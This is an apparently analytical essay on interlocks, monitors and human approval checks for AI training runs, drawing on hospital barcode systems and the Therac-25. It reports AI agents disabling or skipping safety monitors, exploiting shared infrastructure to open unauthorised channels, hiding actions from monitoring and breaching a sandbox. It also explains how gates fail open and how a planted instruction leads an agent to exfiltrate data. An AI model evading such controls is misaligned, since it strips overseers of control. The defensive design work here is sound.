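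The link between a job and its safety case also looks weak. The job's code names the safety case when the job registers, and researchers control that code. If someone copies an old job's code and forgets to update the reference, the new job could run under a safety case written for a smaller model or a different sandbox. Control Room may have a way to catch this, but the published sequence doesn't include one. In the algorithm, the signed evidence has to match the hashes of the dataset and sandbox in use, so a job with the wrong reference would usually fail at the first step.

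Jobs without agents don't need a safety case. That is reasonable for containment, since a model that only labels data has few ways to escape, but such a job can go wrong in other ways. The fault that exposed chains of thought at Anthropic was in the reward function's input. When the grader is a model, its input passes through an inference engine, so the engine would be a good place to search for the planted phrase from the invented plan. Checking only the job ID would not reveal that the grader was receiving the wrong text.

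OpenAI also plans to terminate workloads that lack a monitoring safety case, which would turn an existing rule into an interlock. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for all evaluations with tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It then extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, so a team that is short of chips has a reason to leave the monitor off. Automatic termination would make that pointless. But a safety case is a document and doesn't show that the monitor is running, so it would be safer if RENEW also required a signal from the monitor within the last few seconds.

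ETV Bharat notes that a job's code keeps running after its model output is stopped, and can keep sending requests, all of which the engines refuse. If the model has already started a script that copies files, the script can presumably finish. An operator who wants everything to stop has to shut down the sandbox as well.

Finally, a check on each request can't detect a plan spread over many requests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model whose individual actions could look acceptable while together they led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A sequence interlock wouldn't help much either, because it enforces the order of the steps in the run plan, and the model takes thousands of actions within a single step. OpenAI responded with a monitor that evaluates the session as a whole and can pause it.

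### Can it reach pretraining?

The answer is probably no, but this is an inference from how pretraining works, because OpenAI's list of connected jobs includes reinforcement learning, evaluation, sampling and data processing but not pretraining.

A reinforcement learning run needs a constant supply of model output because its episodes consist of it. If the inference engines reject its requests, the run has no more training data once it has used the episodes already collected. In pretraining, the text comes from files. The training program computes the model's predictions and adjusts the weights on chips it already holds, without sending requests to an inference engine. Post-training on a fixed set of examples works the same way. Control Room could block evaluations of the checkpoints or the generation of artificial training text, but the main computation would continue.

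An interlock for pretraining has to control something else. The most natural choice is the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. It could assign chips for an hour at a time and extend the assignment only if the gate has renewed the job's permission. The interlock could instead control the data. A developer could encrypt the training text in blocks and have the gate release the key to each block only when the run reaches the right phase, which would also enforce the order of the data. A team could still feed in other, unencrypted text unless the program that loads the data rejects it.

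Permissions for pretraining can last much longer than 30 seconds. A model in pretraining doesn't write commands or use tools, so an extra hour does little harm beyond the cost of chip time. Short permissions are also risky, because the chips work in lockstep and one missed renewal could halt thousands of them. The scheduler should also give the program a few minutes' notice before taking the chips away, so that it can save a checkpoint.

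### How in-toto enforces order

Software companies similarly want to verify that a program they are about to install came from the reviewed source code, passed its tests, and was packaged without anyone secretly adding anything along the way. The open-source framework in-toto addresses this with a signed file called a layout.

The layout names each step, the people or machines that may perform it, and the files that go in and come out. Whoever performs a step produces a signed record, called a link, with the hashes of the files before and after. At the end, a program compares the links with the layout. Part of the invented plan might look like this as a layout:

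| Step | Who may sign | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the dataset | Data lead | Raw tasks | Dataset |
| Test the grader | Testing service | Dataset from "Freeze the dataset"; grader | Grader report |
| Train | Training service | The same dataset and grader; grader report | Checkpoint |
| Evaluate | Evaluation service | Checkpoint from "Train" | Scores |

The files establish the order of the steps without relying on clocks or dates. The link for "Train" has to contain the hash of the grader report, and nobody can compute that hash before the report exists. So as long as the training service accurately records its inputs before it starts, the test must have come before training.

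As a result, in-toto also enforces no order between steps that share no files. Training can run without the network test report, so if the layout doesn't list that report as an input to training, the team could test the network after training and the links would still match. An easy but slightly artificial solution is for the layout to list the report as an input, even though the training program doesn't use it.

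A layout can also require several people to perform a step separately and sign their results, and verification fails if the hashes differ. For steps that should always produce the same files, such as building a program from source code, this comes close to the independent checks that hospitals rarely achieve. Copying a colleague's answer is harder when each person's own machine has to produce the files, though this can't make two people think independently.

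In-toto is not an interlock on its own, because verification normally happens at the end, before somebody installs the software. It would detect a missing sandbox test before release, but after the training run had used its 100,000 chip-hours and the model could already have escaped. To use in-toto as an interlock, an AI developer would need to verify the links collected so far each time ADVANCE runs.

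A link for every step would also let developers trace what a misaligned model was later used for, by searching for the model's hash among the inputs of later steps. According to OpenAI's guidelines, developers should be able to identify all of these uses, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can remove the model's influence.

### Admission control

Large computing clusters often run on Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns programs to machines. Its operators can install admission controllers, which inspect each request to start a program and can reject it before anything runs. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that used Kubernetes with admission controller policies. OpenAI has restructured its research systems since then, but many developers will have a similar place to install a gate.

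Google's Binary Authorization is a ready-made gate of this kind. It works on container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. An operator writes a policy that lists the required attestations, which are signed statements that an image has passed a particular check. When somebody tries to deploy an image, the service looks for valid signatures on its exact hash and blocks the deployment if any are missing. A dry-run mode lets every deployment through but records which ones the policy would have blocked. A developer could use it for a few weeks to find out how many legitimate jobs a new gate would block.

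Such a policy checks that all the signatures exist, but not their order. To enforce an order, each signer has to refuse to sign until the previous signature is in place. For example, the service that signs "sandbox tested" would first look for "dataset reviewed". This works, but it spreads the order of the plan over several programs, and anyone who changes the plan has to update all of them. Keeping the order in one state machine is less error-prone.

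Admission control acts when a job starts, but a training run can then last for weeks. Admission control is therefore a good place for ADVANCE, while the inference engines or the scheduler are better for RENEW.

It could also help with a weakness in Control Room. The check works only if every engine performs it, and a researcher with access to a model's weights might start an engine that doesn't. OpenAI continuously searches, partly with AI agents, for engines that bypass or disable the check, but these searches find an engine only after it has started. If the cluster admitted only engine images whose hashes were on an approved list, and released the keys to the weights only to those engines, most engines without the check would never start.

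### Separating the gate from the people who run the job

An interlock doesn't work if the team that wants to start the run can change the gate or the limits it enforces, as the researcher in the chemistry campaign did without bad intent. Whoever runs a job should therefore not be able to edit its gate or limits.

For the bug-fixing run, a developer might divide the powers like this:

| Role | Can | Cannot |
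|---|---|---|
| Training team | Propose plans, submit jobs | Sign approvals or test reports, change the gate |
| Approvers | Sign a plan or refuse to | Submit jobs under that plan, change the gate |
| Testing service | Sign test reports | Submit jobs, change the plan |
| Gate team | Change the gate's code, with the safety lead's signature | Submit training jobs, sign approvals |

Any one person in the table should be able to stop the run. It makes sense to require several signatures to start it, because a mistaken start can do irreversible damage, while a mistaken stop wastes some chip time.

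The gate team needs a second signature to change the gate's rules. Without one, a member who wants to help a colleague meet a deadline could change "less than 24 hours old" to "less than 240" in a few seconds, and every later decision would look normal in the log. Because the gate team is separate from the teams it checks, a team with a legitimate problem has to wait for somebody else to fix the gate. If that regularly takes days, people will look for ways around the gate, so the gate team has to be on call whenever runs can start.

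Separating people's roles isn't enough if the computers are shared. In the July incident, according to CIOL, OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and set up unauthorised communication channels. A gate that runs on the same machines as the jobs, or stores its keys there, would be within reach of the models it is meant to contain. The gate should have its own machines and accept only a few simple kinds of request from the research cluster.

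An AI agent that works through an engineer's account can do whatever the engineer can. If that engineer is on the gate team and also helps with training runs, the agent can both edit the gate and submit training jobs, even though the organisation chart shows two separate roles. Agents should therefore have their own accounts, without permission to change the gate.

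## How interlocks fail

The best measurements of how well interlocks work come from hospitals. Before giving a dose, a nurse scans one barcode on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband, and software raises an alert if either doesn't match the doctor's order. This is a weak interlock, because the nurse can override the alert. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) compares hospital units before and after they adopted such a system, using observations of 14,041 doses. Leaving aside doses given early or late, the error rate fell from 11.5% to 6.8%. The rate of errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

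This was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. Still, the benefit is much clearer than the one observers found when two nurses double-checked a dose together. By 2016, 92.6% of US hospitals scanned barcodes at the bedside, up from 1.5% in 2002, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*.

More than half of the errors remained, however. The only errors that disappeared completely were mistakes in copying doctors' orders into the medication record, which had affected 6.1% of orders, presumably because software now transferred the orders. An AI developer can likewise have software generate a run's settings directly from the approved plan. Most steps can't be eliminated this way, and the interlocks that guard them can fail in several ways.

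### The rule doesn't match the plan

An interlock enforces its rule as written, which may differ from what the approvers meant. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode scanning at five hospitals. In one of their examples, the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets, which made up the dose the doctor wanted, but the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet.

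People quickly notice a rule that is too strict because it stops them from working, but a rule that is too lax can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a plan requires a network test less than 24 hours old, but the gate measures the test's age from when somebody filed the report. A team could file the report on a week-old test this morning and start training this afternoon. Nobody would complain, and the log would show a valid approval.

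Leveson and Turner (1993) write in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as failing to provide for a situation, rather than in the code.

The remedy is to test the gate with jobs it should reject. The invented plan for the bug-fixing model has nine states, counting "Paused" and "Ended", so a program can try all 81 possible moves, including moves from a state to itself, in seconds. Testers can then submit fourteen more jobs, each violating a different one of the plan's fourteen preconditions. For the five preconditions that need judgement, they leave out a signature. Someone other than the rule's author should write these tests from the approved plan, so that they are an independent check.

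### The Therac-25

A gate with the right rule can still have a bug in its program. A famous example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In one mode, the machine treated patients with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. In the other, a beam about 100 times stronger hit a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, the patient received a massive overdose.

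The Therac-20, an earlier radiation therapy machine, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software and left out some of this hardware. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died.

Race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of two processes, played an important part. The software tested a shared value in one operation and changed it in another, so another process could interfere between the two. (The lock in the ADVANCE procedure prevents the same kind of fault.) Some of the accidents happened only because an operator acted within a very short window, which helps explain why thousands of hours of use had not exposed the problem.

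The Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors as the Therac-25, but it injured nobody because its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers shouldn't remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe.

AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was not certain that all the software errors had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent further catastrophes. The same standard is sensible for a gate, because its developers will probably never find every bug and something else has to limit the damage.

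For an AI run, the second safeguard will usually be software too, but it can be separate from the first. The gate might count the chip-hours a run has used, while the scheduler cuts the run off at the same limit using its own meter. The two must not share a weak point. If both read the limit from one file and somebody types an extra zero, both will allow ten times the intended chip-hours. Even hardware safeguards can lose their independence this way. Leveson notes in a later article, *The Therac-25*, that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them.

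### Stale or false evidence

In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, expecting the machine to deliver the dose, but it stopped again with the same message. After five attempts, the machine required a full reset. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

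A strong beam that the magnets hadn't spread out saturated the machine's radiation sensors, so they indicated a low dose when the danger was greatest. Neither the operator nor the software had another way to detect it.

Evidence for an AI run can fail in the same direction. Suppose the gate requires a log showing that every attempt to connect from the sandbox to the internet failed. If the program that writes the log has crashed, the log contains no successful connections, and a badly written rule will accept it. The test should include a connection that is supposed to succeed, such as one to a harmless server inside the sandbox. If that connection is missing from the log, the gate should reject the whole report. Engineers should similarly test the search for chains of thought in a grader's input by first confirming that it finds the planted phrase in a text that contains it.

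An interlock can also fail when its evidence is genuine but describes the wrong thing. Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, desks, supply cabinets and nurses' belt loops. Scanning a copy shows only that someone had it, but the software accepts the scan as proof that the nurse is next to the patient. Some nurses also recorded medicines as given before the patient had swallowed them, because the software prompted them for the record immediately after the scan.

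An engineer under time pressure might test a spare copy of the sandbox because the real one is busy. To prevent this, the gate can request the test itself and have the testing service run it in the sandbox assigned to the job. Because the team no longer supplies the evidence, it has no opportunity to supply the wrong evidence and much less temptation to do so.

### Jobs that never reach the gate

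In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents doing ordinary work had launched some software without the required monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

A gate logs only the requests it receives, so its records don't show jobs that bypass it. A dashboard may show that 100% of registered jobs have a monitor while any number of unregistered jobs run without one. Relying on jobs to report themselves doesn't help either, since a job that skipped registration can also fail to report it.

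Developers therefore have to check coverage from outside the job. They need an inventory from a system that every job must use and no job can edit, such as the scheduler that assigns the chips. If the scheduler shows 10,000 chips in use and the jobs registered with the gate account for 9,700, somebody has to explain the other 300. The same comparison works for monitoring. If the inference engines produced 50 billion tokens yesterday and the monitors received 48 billion, the 2 billion unmonitored tokens are only 4% of the total, but they could be the entire output of the job that most needed monitoring.

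A company's scheduler doesn't track chips that a team has rented from an outside provider, so the inventory can miss them. The invoices are worth checking too.

When an outside inventory finds an unregistered job, the developer should also change the default that let it run. Jobs started by other jobs are easy to overlook because the first job was approved and the jobs that follow seem to be covered by that approval. Each new job should need its own permission, and the platform should attach the monitor instead of leaving that to whoever launches the job.

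Hospitals also have places their scanners don't reach. Koppel and colleagues analysed a month of records from four hospitals and found 373 cases in which nurses hadn't scanned the patient because the location, such as an operating room, didn't allow it. The hospitals could count these cases because the software made nurses give a reason for going ahead without a scan, whereas a job that never contacts the gate leaves no such entry.

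### Gates that fail open

An interlock can also fail because something it depends on is missing. Jarmak describes a gate for AI coding agents that was supposed to block any change to the code until somebody had reproduced the fault being fixed. It stopped enforcing this rule when a program it needed was missing. Jarmak also found that some scripts in an approval queue for decisions that agents weren't allowed to make let actions through when a component was missing. Both cases come from Jarmak's own systems, so they don't show how common the problem is.

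A script that blocks an action only when a checking program reports a fault will allow every action on a machine where that program isn't installed. The log will look normal, because a working script with nothing to block also records no refusals.

Jarmak recommends removing each of a gate's dependencies in turn and checking whether the gate still blocks the action. Testers should also try expired approvals, timeouts and other routes to the same action. The tests should run in an isolated environment, because the action goes ahead if the gate fails. In the project with the missing program, the developers documented the weakness and did not treat installing the gate as proof that it covered the work.

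A test like this shows only how the gate behaved that day. To catch later failures, a developer can have a program submit a harmless job with an expired approval every hour. If the job starts, the gate has failed, and the program can alert the gate team.

Failing closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does, is safer than failing open, but it stops everyone from starting jobs whenever the gate is out of order. Suppose a gate depends on five services that fail independently, and each works 99.9% of the time. All five work at once about 99.5% of the time, so the gate is out of order for roughly 44 hours a year. A gate that fails open would let anyone start a job during those hours.

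A gap of half a percent might be acceptable for honest mistakes, but the calculation assumes that failures happen at random. A model or an employee who can disable one of the five services can control when the gate is open.

### Too many refusals

People work around an interlock that keeps interrupting them. A therapist at one clinic reported that dose-rate faults stopped a Therac-25 an average of 40 times on some days. Operators could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times in a row, and they got used to doing so because the faults had usually been harmless. After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make these faults end the treatment. Leveson and Turner report that AECL instead reduced the retries allowed from five to three.

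Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workarounds to barcode scanning and 31 causes. In a month of records from four hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. That comes to more than 1,000 medicine overrides a day, too many for anyone to investigate.

Equipment problems accounted for many of the overrides. Of 6,035 nurse overrides of the patient check, about 60% involved a missing or unreadable wristband and 22% involved dead batteries or other broken equipment. To avoid dead batteries, staff charged them constantly, which wore them out faster, and one hospital system eventually replaced all of them. On some medicines, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode and made it unreadable.

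For about three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the only recorded reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan. A hospital can't tell from that whether to buy new scanners, print better labels or train its nurses. A gate for AI runs should record which check failed and why, so the gate team can fix the most common false refusals first.

Making the gate harder to override can also cause harm. In a trial led by Strom at the University of Pennsylvania, 1,981 clinicians worked under either standard practice or a nearly hard stop when they tried to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. To override the stop, clinicians usually had to call the pharmacy.

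The hard stop worked much better than standard practice. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of hard-stop alerts, compared with 13.5% in the standard-practice group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days, but none of the patients came to harm.

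The trial counted any order that the clinician gave up on as a success. These successes presumably included some of the delayed treatments, because the data don't distinguish patients who needed the drug and went without it from patients who were better off without it. A developer who reports how many jobs a gate has refused has the same problem. Somebody has to review a sample of the refusals afterwards and decide which were right. If 45 out of 50 were wrong, engineers will soon take a refusal to mean that the gate is broken.

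Delaying a training run rarely hurts anyone, so hard stops suit AI runs better than they suit prescriptions. The exception is work that reduces a danger, such as pausing a run, restoring a monitor or repairing a leaking sandbox. A gate that blocks this work because a signature is missing could prolong the problem it is meant to prevent, so the work should never have to wait for the gate.

### Trusting the gate too much

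Even a gate that rarely causes trouble can be dangerous, because people stop looking for the mistakes it is supposed to catch. An operator involved in one of the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, recalled in testimony being told during training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. When a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told a technician "You burned me", the technician replied that this was not possible. The radiation had injured the patient so badly that she lost a breast and the use of an arm.

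The manufacturer, AECL, was just as confident. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, it said an overdose was impossible and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine overdosed another patient.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. It gave no justification for the figure and explicitly left out programming errors. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault. When a safety case gives a figure for a gate's reliability, reviewers should first ask which kinds of failure the figure leaves out.

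Trust in an interlock also weakens the human checks around it. Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses relied on the scanner's alarm and no longer read the label on the medicine. Suppose a gate misses 5% of mistakes and a person misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 1% of mistakes get past both, but if the person stops looking because the gate is there, 5% get through. That is still better than the person alone, but if the company's safety case assumed 1%, the risk is five times what the approvers accepted.

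A gate can keep people checking runs themselves by listing what it hasn't checked. A green tick next to "Start training" suggests that everything is in order. A message such as "network test passed 3 hours ago; no automatic check of what the tasks teach" gives the research lead a reason to look at the tasks. Teams can then run drills with deliberate faults to see whether anyone looks.

People also need to be able to dispute a gate's result. Leveson and Turner point out that the patients' reactions were the only real indication of how serious the Therac-25's problems were, and for months the people in charge explained those reactions away. If an engineer reports that a supposedly sealed sandbox has downloaded a file from the internet, the run should stop while somebody checks whether the engineer or the gate is wrong.

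## Choosing a check for each step

Human checks and interlocks fail in different ways, so a cautious developer might put both on every step. That takes a lot of staff time, and a gate can make the people around it less careful. A better starting point is to let software test every precondition it can and give the others to a named person. Five questions help to decide how strong the check on a particular step should be and who or what should carry it out:

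- Can a machine test the precondition?
- Can anyone undo the step?
- How often does it occur?
- How fast must the check be?
- Might whoever performs the step want to get past the check?

### What each answer speaks for

A program should check any precondition it can test, such as whether two hashes match, because it runs the test the same way every time. Preconditions that need judgement go to a person.

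Some preconditions are testable in principle, but the evidence is missing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) distinguishes between a search that found nothing, a search that failed, and evidence that is out of date. When the gate refuses, it should show a person which of these happened. That person should then rerun the network test, for example, rather than guess its result.

Steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, should have both a human decision and an interlock. If a mistake only wastes time, the team can check less often. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised AI agents on tasks with many steps. Participants finished about 14% faster when the agent asked for confirmation at calculated points during the task than when it asked only at the end.

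A simplified calculation gives a rough interval. Let c be the time a check takes, t the time a step takes and p the chance that a step goes wrong. Checking after every n steps costs c/n per step. A mistake wastes about half of the n steps, which adds pnt/2 per step. The total is lowest when

n = √(2c / pt).

With 15-minute checks, one-hour steps and a 2% chance of a mistake, the team should check every five steps. The formula doesn't apply to a step that can do harm before the next check.

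Software is better for checking frequent steps, because constant approval requests lead to approval fatigue. For a step that occurs once a year, writing and testing a rule may take longer than having a person check it. But people are out of practice at rare steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated work erodes the skills that oversight requires, so teams should rehearse rare steps.

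A check that has to finish within seconds must be automatic. If a decision needs both speed and judgement, software can pause the work immediately and a person can decide whether it continues. For example, OpenAI's monitor for long-running models pauses a session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm.

A checklist may be enough if everyone involved wants the check to work, but not if an engineer has a deadline to meet or an AI model performing the step might look for a way around the check. In those cases, the check has to run where the engineer or model can't change it, and somebody should attack it before the run depends on it. METR and Redwood Research did this in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after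 security overhaul* (2026).

Sometimes the answers call for different checks. Giving an AI agent access to another internal system, for example, may happen often, be hard to undo and be impossible for a machine to judge. No check handles that well, so it's better to change the step, for instance by giving the agent access to a copy of the system for an hour.

### Signed approval

Many steps need a judgement that nobody should be able to skip. Usually, a person makes the judgement and software blocks the step until that person signs an approval. In the invented plan for the bug-fixing model, for example, training needs a signed safety case.

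The gate can't make the safety lead read the document, but how it presents a request affects how well people judge that request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a document cause the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved that recipient and the problem happened several steps earlier.

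Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. That fell to 43% with the exact details of the action, and to about 33% with the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier events. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, plus an explanation of their combined consequence, and approved 24%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but seeing the relevant facts clearly helped. Volunteers in the fourth group also approved somewhat fewer legitimate requests than those who saw only the short description, 86% against 92%.

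An approval screen for a training run should therefore show more than a job name and a button. If an engineer changed the grader after its test, the screen should show that next to the test result. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

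Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracked where the contents of each file came from and blocked forbidden or uncertain actions. It reduced the attack success rate from 43% to 5% for one agent and from 48% to 6% for another. Each agent completed only four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But when some of the records were missing, blocking every uncertain action cut completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, which is a good use of scarce reviewers.

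### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. A run has 200 steps, and four of them (2%) deviate from the plan. People who check every step catch 90% of the deviations, so they miss an average of 0.4 per run.

An interlock catches 99.9% of the deviations that its rules can express, but they can express only 70%. Out of 4 deviations, it therefore catches almost all of the 2.8 that its rules can express and misses the other 1.2. If people also check every step and stay alert, they catch 90% of those 1.2, and 0.12 get through. If they trust the software so much that they catch only 50%, 0.6 get through, which is more than the 0.4 that alert people would miss without an interlock.

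Suppose also that a human check takes 15 minutes, that 60 of the 200 steps involve judgement, and that the interlock blocks two correct steps, each of which takes three hours to sort out.

| Arrangement | Missed deviations | Reviewer hours | Idle cluster hours from false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check every step | 0.4 | 50 | 0 |
| Interlock alone | 1.2 | 0 | 6 |
| Both on every step, people alert | 0.12 | 50 | 6 |
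| Both on every step, people catch 50% | 0.6 | 50 | 6 |
| Interlock, with alert people only on the 60 judgement steps | 0.12 | 15 | 6 |

The last row is the most attractive. Not having people repeat the interlock's tests saves 35 reviewer hours per run and allows only about one extra deviation in 400 runs. An occasional spot check is still worthwhile, because a gate can break without anyone noticing. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, the false refusals waste 60,000 chip-hours. The cluster may also have to wait for the reviewers, unless they can do their checks in advance.

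Adding an interlock reduces missed deviations as long as people's miss rate rises by less than a factor of 1/(1 − coverage), where coverage is the share of deviations that the rules can express. With 70% coverage that factor is about 3.3, so people can go from missing 10% to missing 33% before the interlock does net harm. With 90% coverage, the interlock alone misses about 10% of deviations, the same share that people missed without it.

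The example assumes that people spot every kind of deviation equally well, but those a machine can't test for are probably harder for people to spot too. If alert people catch only 80% of them, the combination misses 0.24 deviations instead of 0.12.

### How much people relax

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little and missing its failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. The interlock in the example is right on about 98% of steps, so it's the kind of system that people stop watching.

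*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared students who monitored simulated flight instruments with and without a warning aid. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, almost 14 times the 0.18 missed by students without it. That is far above the limit of 3.3 times in the worked example.

In a second experiment, the effect was much smaller. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students lists of medicines that each included one the patient shouldn't have. The students missed 49% of these errors without software, 8% when software raised a correct alert, and 78% when it raised no alert for the error. The increase from 49% to 78% is a factor of only 1.6, partly because the students missed so many errors without software. Whenever the software missed an error,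 it also raised a false alert about a safe medicine, which may have distracted the students.

Warning people about the software didn't prevent complacency in either experiment. Lyell and colleagues told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and asked them to always double-check. Skitka's students relied on their aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

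Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A wrong suggestion is more like a gate that displays a false "passed" than one that displays nothing.

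There is less agreement about workload. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists multitasking and the end of a shift among the conditions that worsen complacency. But Lyell and colleagues found that neither interruptions nor more complicated cases made a difference.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an engineer's work. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a second look. The experiment had no group working without automatic checks, so it doesn't show how many faults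 people missed because of the checks.

Seeing a failure made the participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that occasional drills are better for measuring alertness than for maintaining it.

Too much trust in software may also have contributed to OpenAI's sandbox breach of September 2026. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", in a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff may have assumed the run was acceptable because it hadn't been stopped automatically, but the company's account is too short to be sure.

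### Mostly people or mostly software?

One argument for relying mostly on human checks is that people can catch deviations nobody foresaw. In the 1991 radiation accident, an observer's casual question exposed the wrong chart. An automated gate can't test for something its designers didn't think of. People can also notice that the plan itself is wrong. Rules go out of date quickly in research that changes every month, and if the rules cover only 30% of deviations, an interlock alone misses an average of 2.8 of the four deviations in the example. Each green tick also encourages people to look less closely. A developer with a few important runs may do better to spend its money on careful reviewers who know that nothing else will catch a mistake.

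Supporters of mostly automated checking can reply that few reviewers catch 90% of deviations. The medical students caught 51% of errors without any software, and hospital staff hardly ever carried out the independent double checks they were required to do. If people catch only 60% of the deviations in the example, they miss 1.6 per run, more than the interlock does. Rules also accumulate, because each rule engineers write for a deviation applies to every later run, while experienced reviewers get tired or change jobs. And automation can be worth using even if it makes people complacent. Skitka's students responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events with the imperfect aid and 83.7 without it.

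Whether an interlock alone works better than human checks alone depends mostly on which catches the larger share of deviations. A developer can estimate the interlock's share by counting how many past deviations its rules would have caught, and people's share by planting harmless faults and counting how many they find. The interlock estimate will probably be too high, because records of past deviations leave out the ones nobody noticed.

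### Suitability by setting

A small research group that trains modest models can rely mostly on human checks. If an automated gate takes 700 hours to build and saves 35 reviewer hours per run, the group recovers that time only after 20 runs, when it may be working on something else. A spending limit in the scheduler and a script that checks the dataset's hash take little enough work to be worth using anyway. A colleague from another project can independently check the few steps that could do real harm.

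Large-scale pretraining usually leaves time for human judgement, but interruptions are very expensive. A false refusal that stops 50,000 chips for three hours wastes 150,000 chip-hours, more than the training budget of the invented bug-fixing run. Senior staff should therefore make the main decisions before the run starts, and software should require their signatures and enforce the budget and the approved envelope. If a minor test fails later, the software should alert an engineer and let the run continue.

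Reinforcement learning with tools needs much more automation, because the model acts quickly and may try to escape its restricted environment. At OpenAI, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. People still have to judge the safety case and decide what the model may access. Before OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October 2026, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

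External release is rare, depends heavily on judgement and seldom has to happen within the hour, so people should decide. An interlock can keep the release system from loading any checkpoint except the one the committee signed. This matters most when a company publishes the weights, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still switch the model off.

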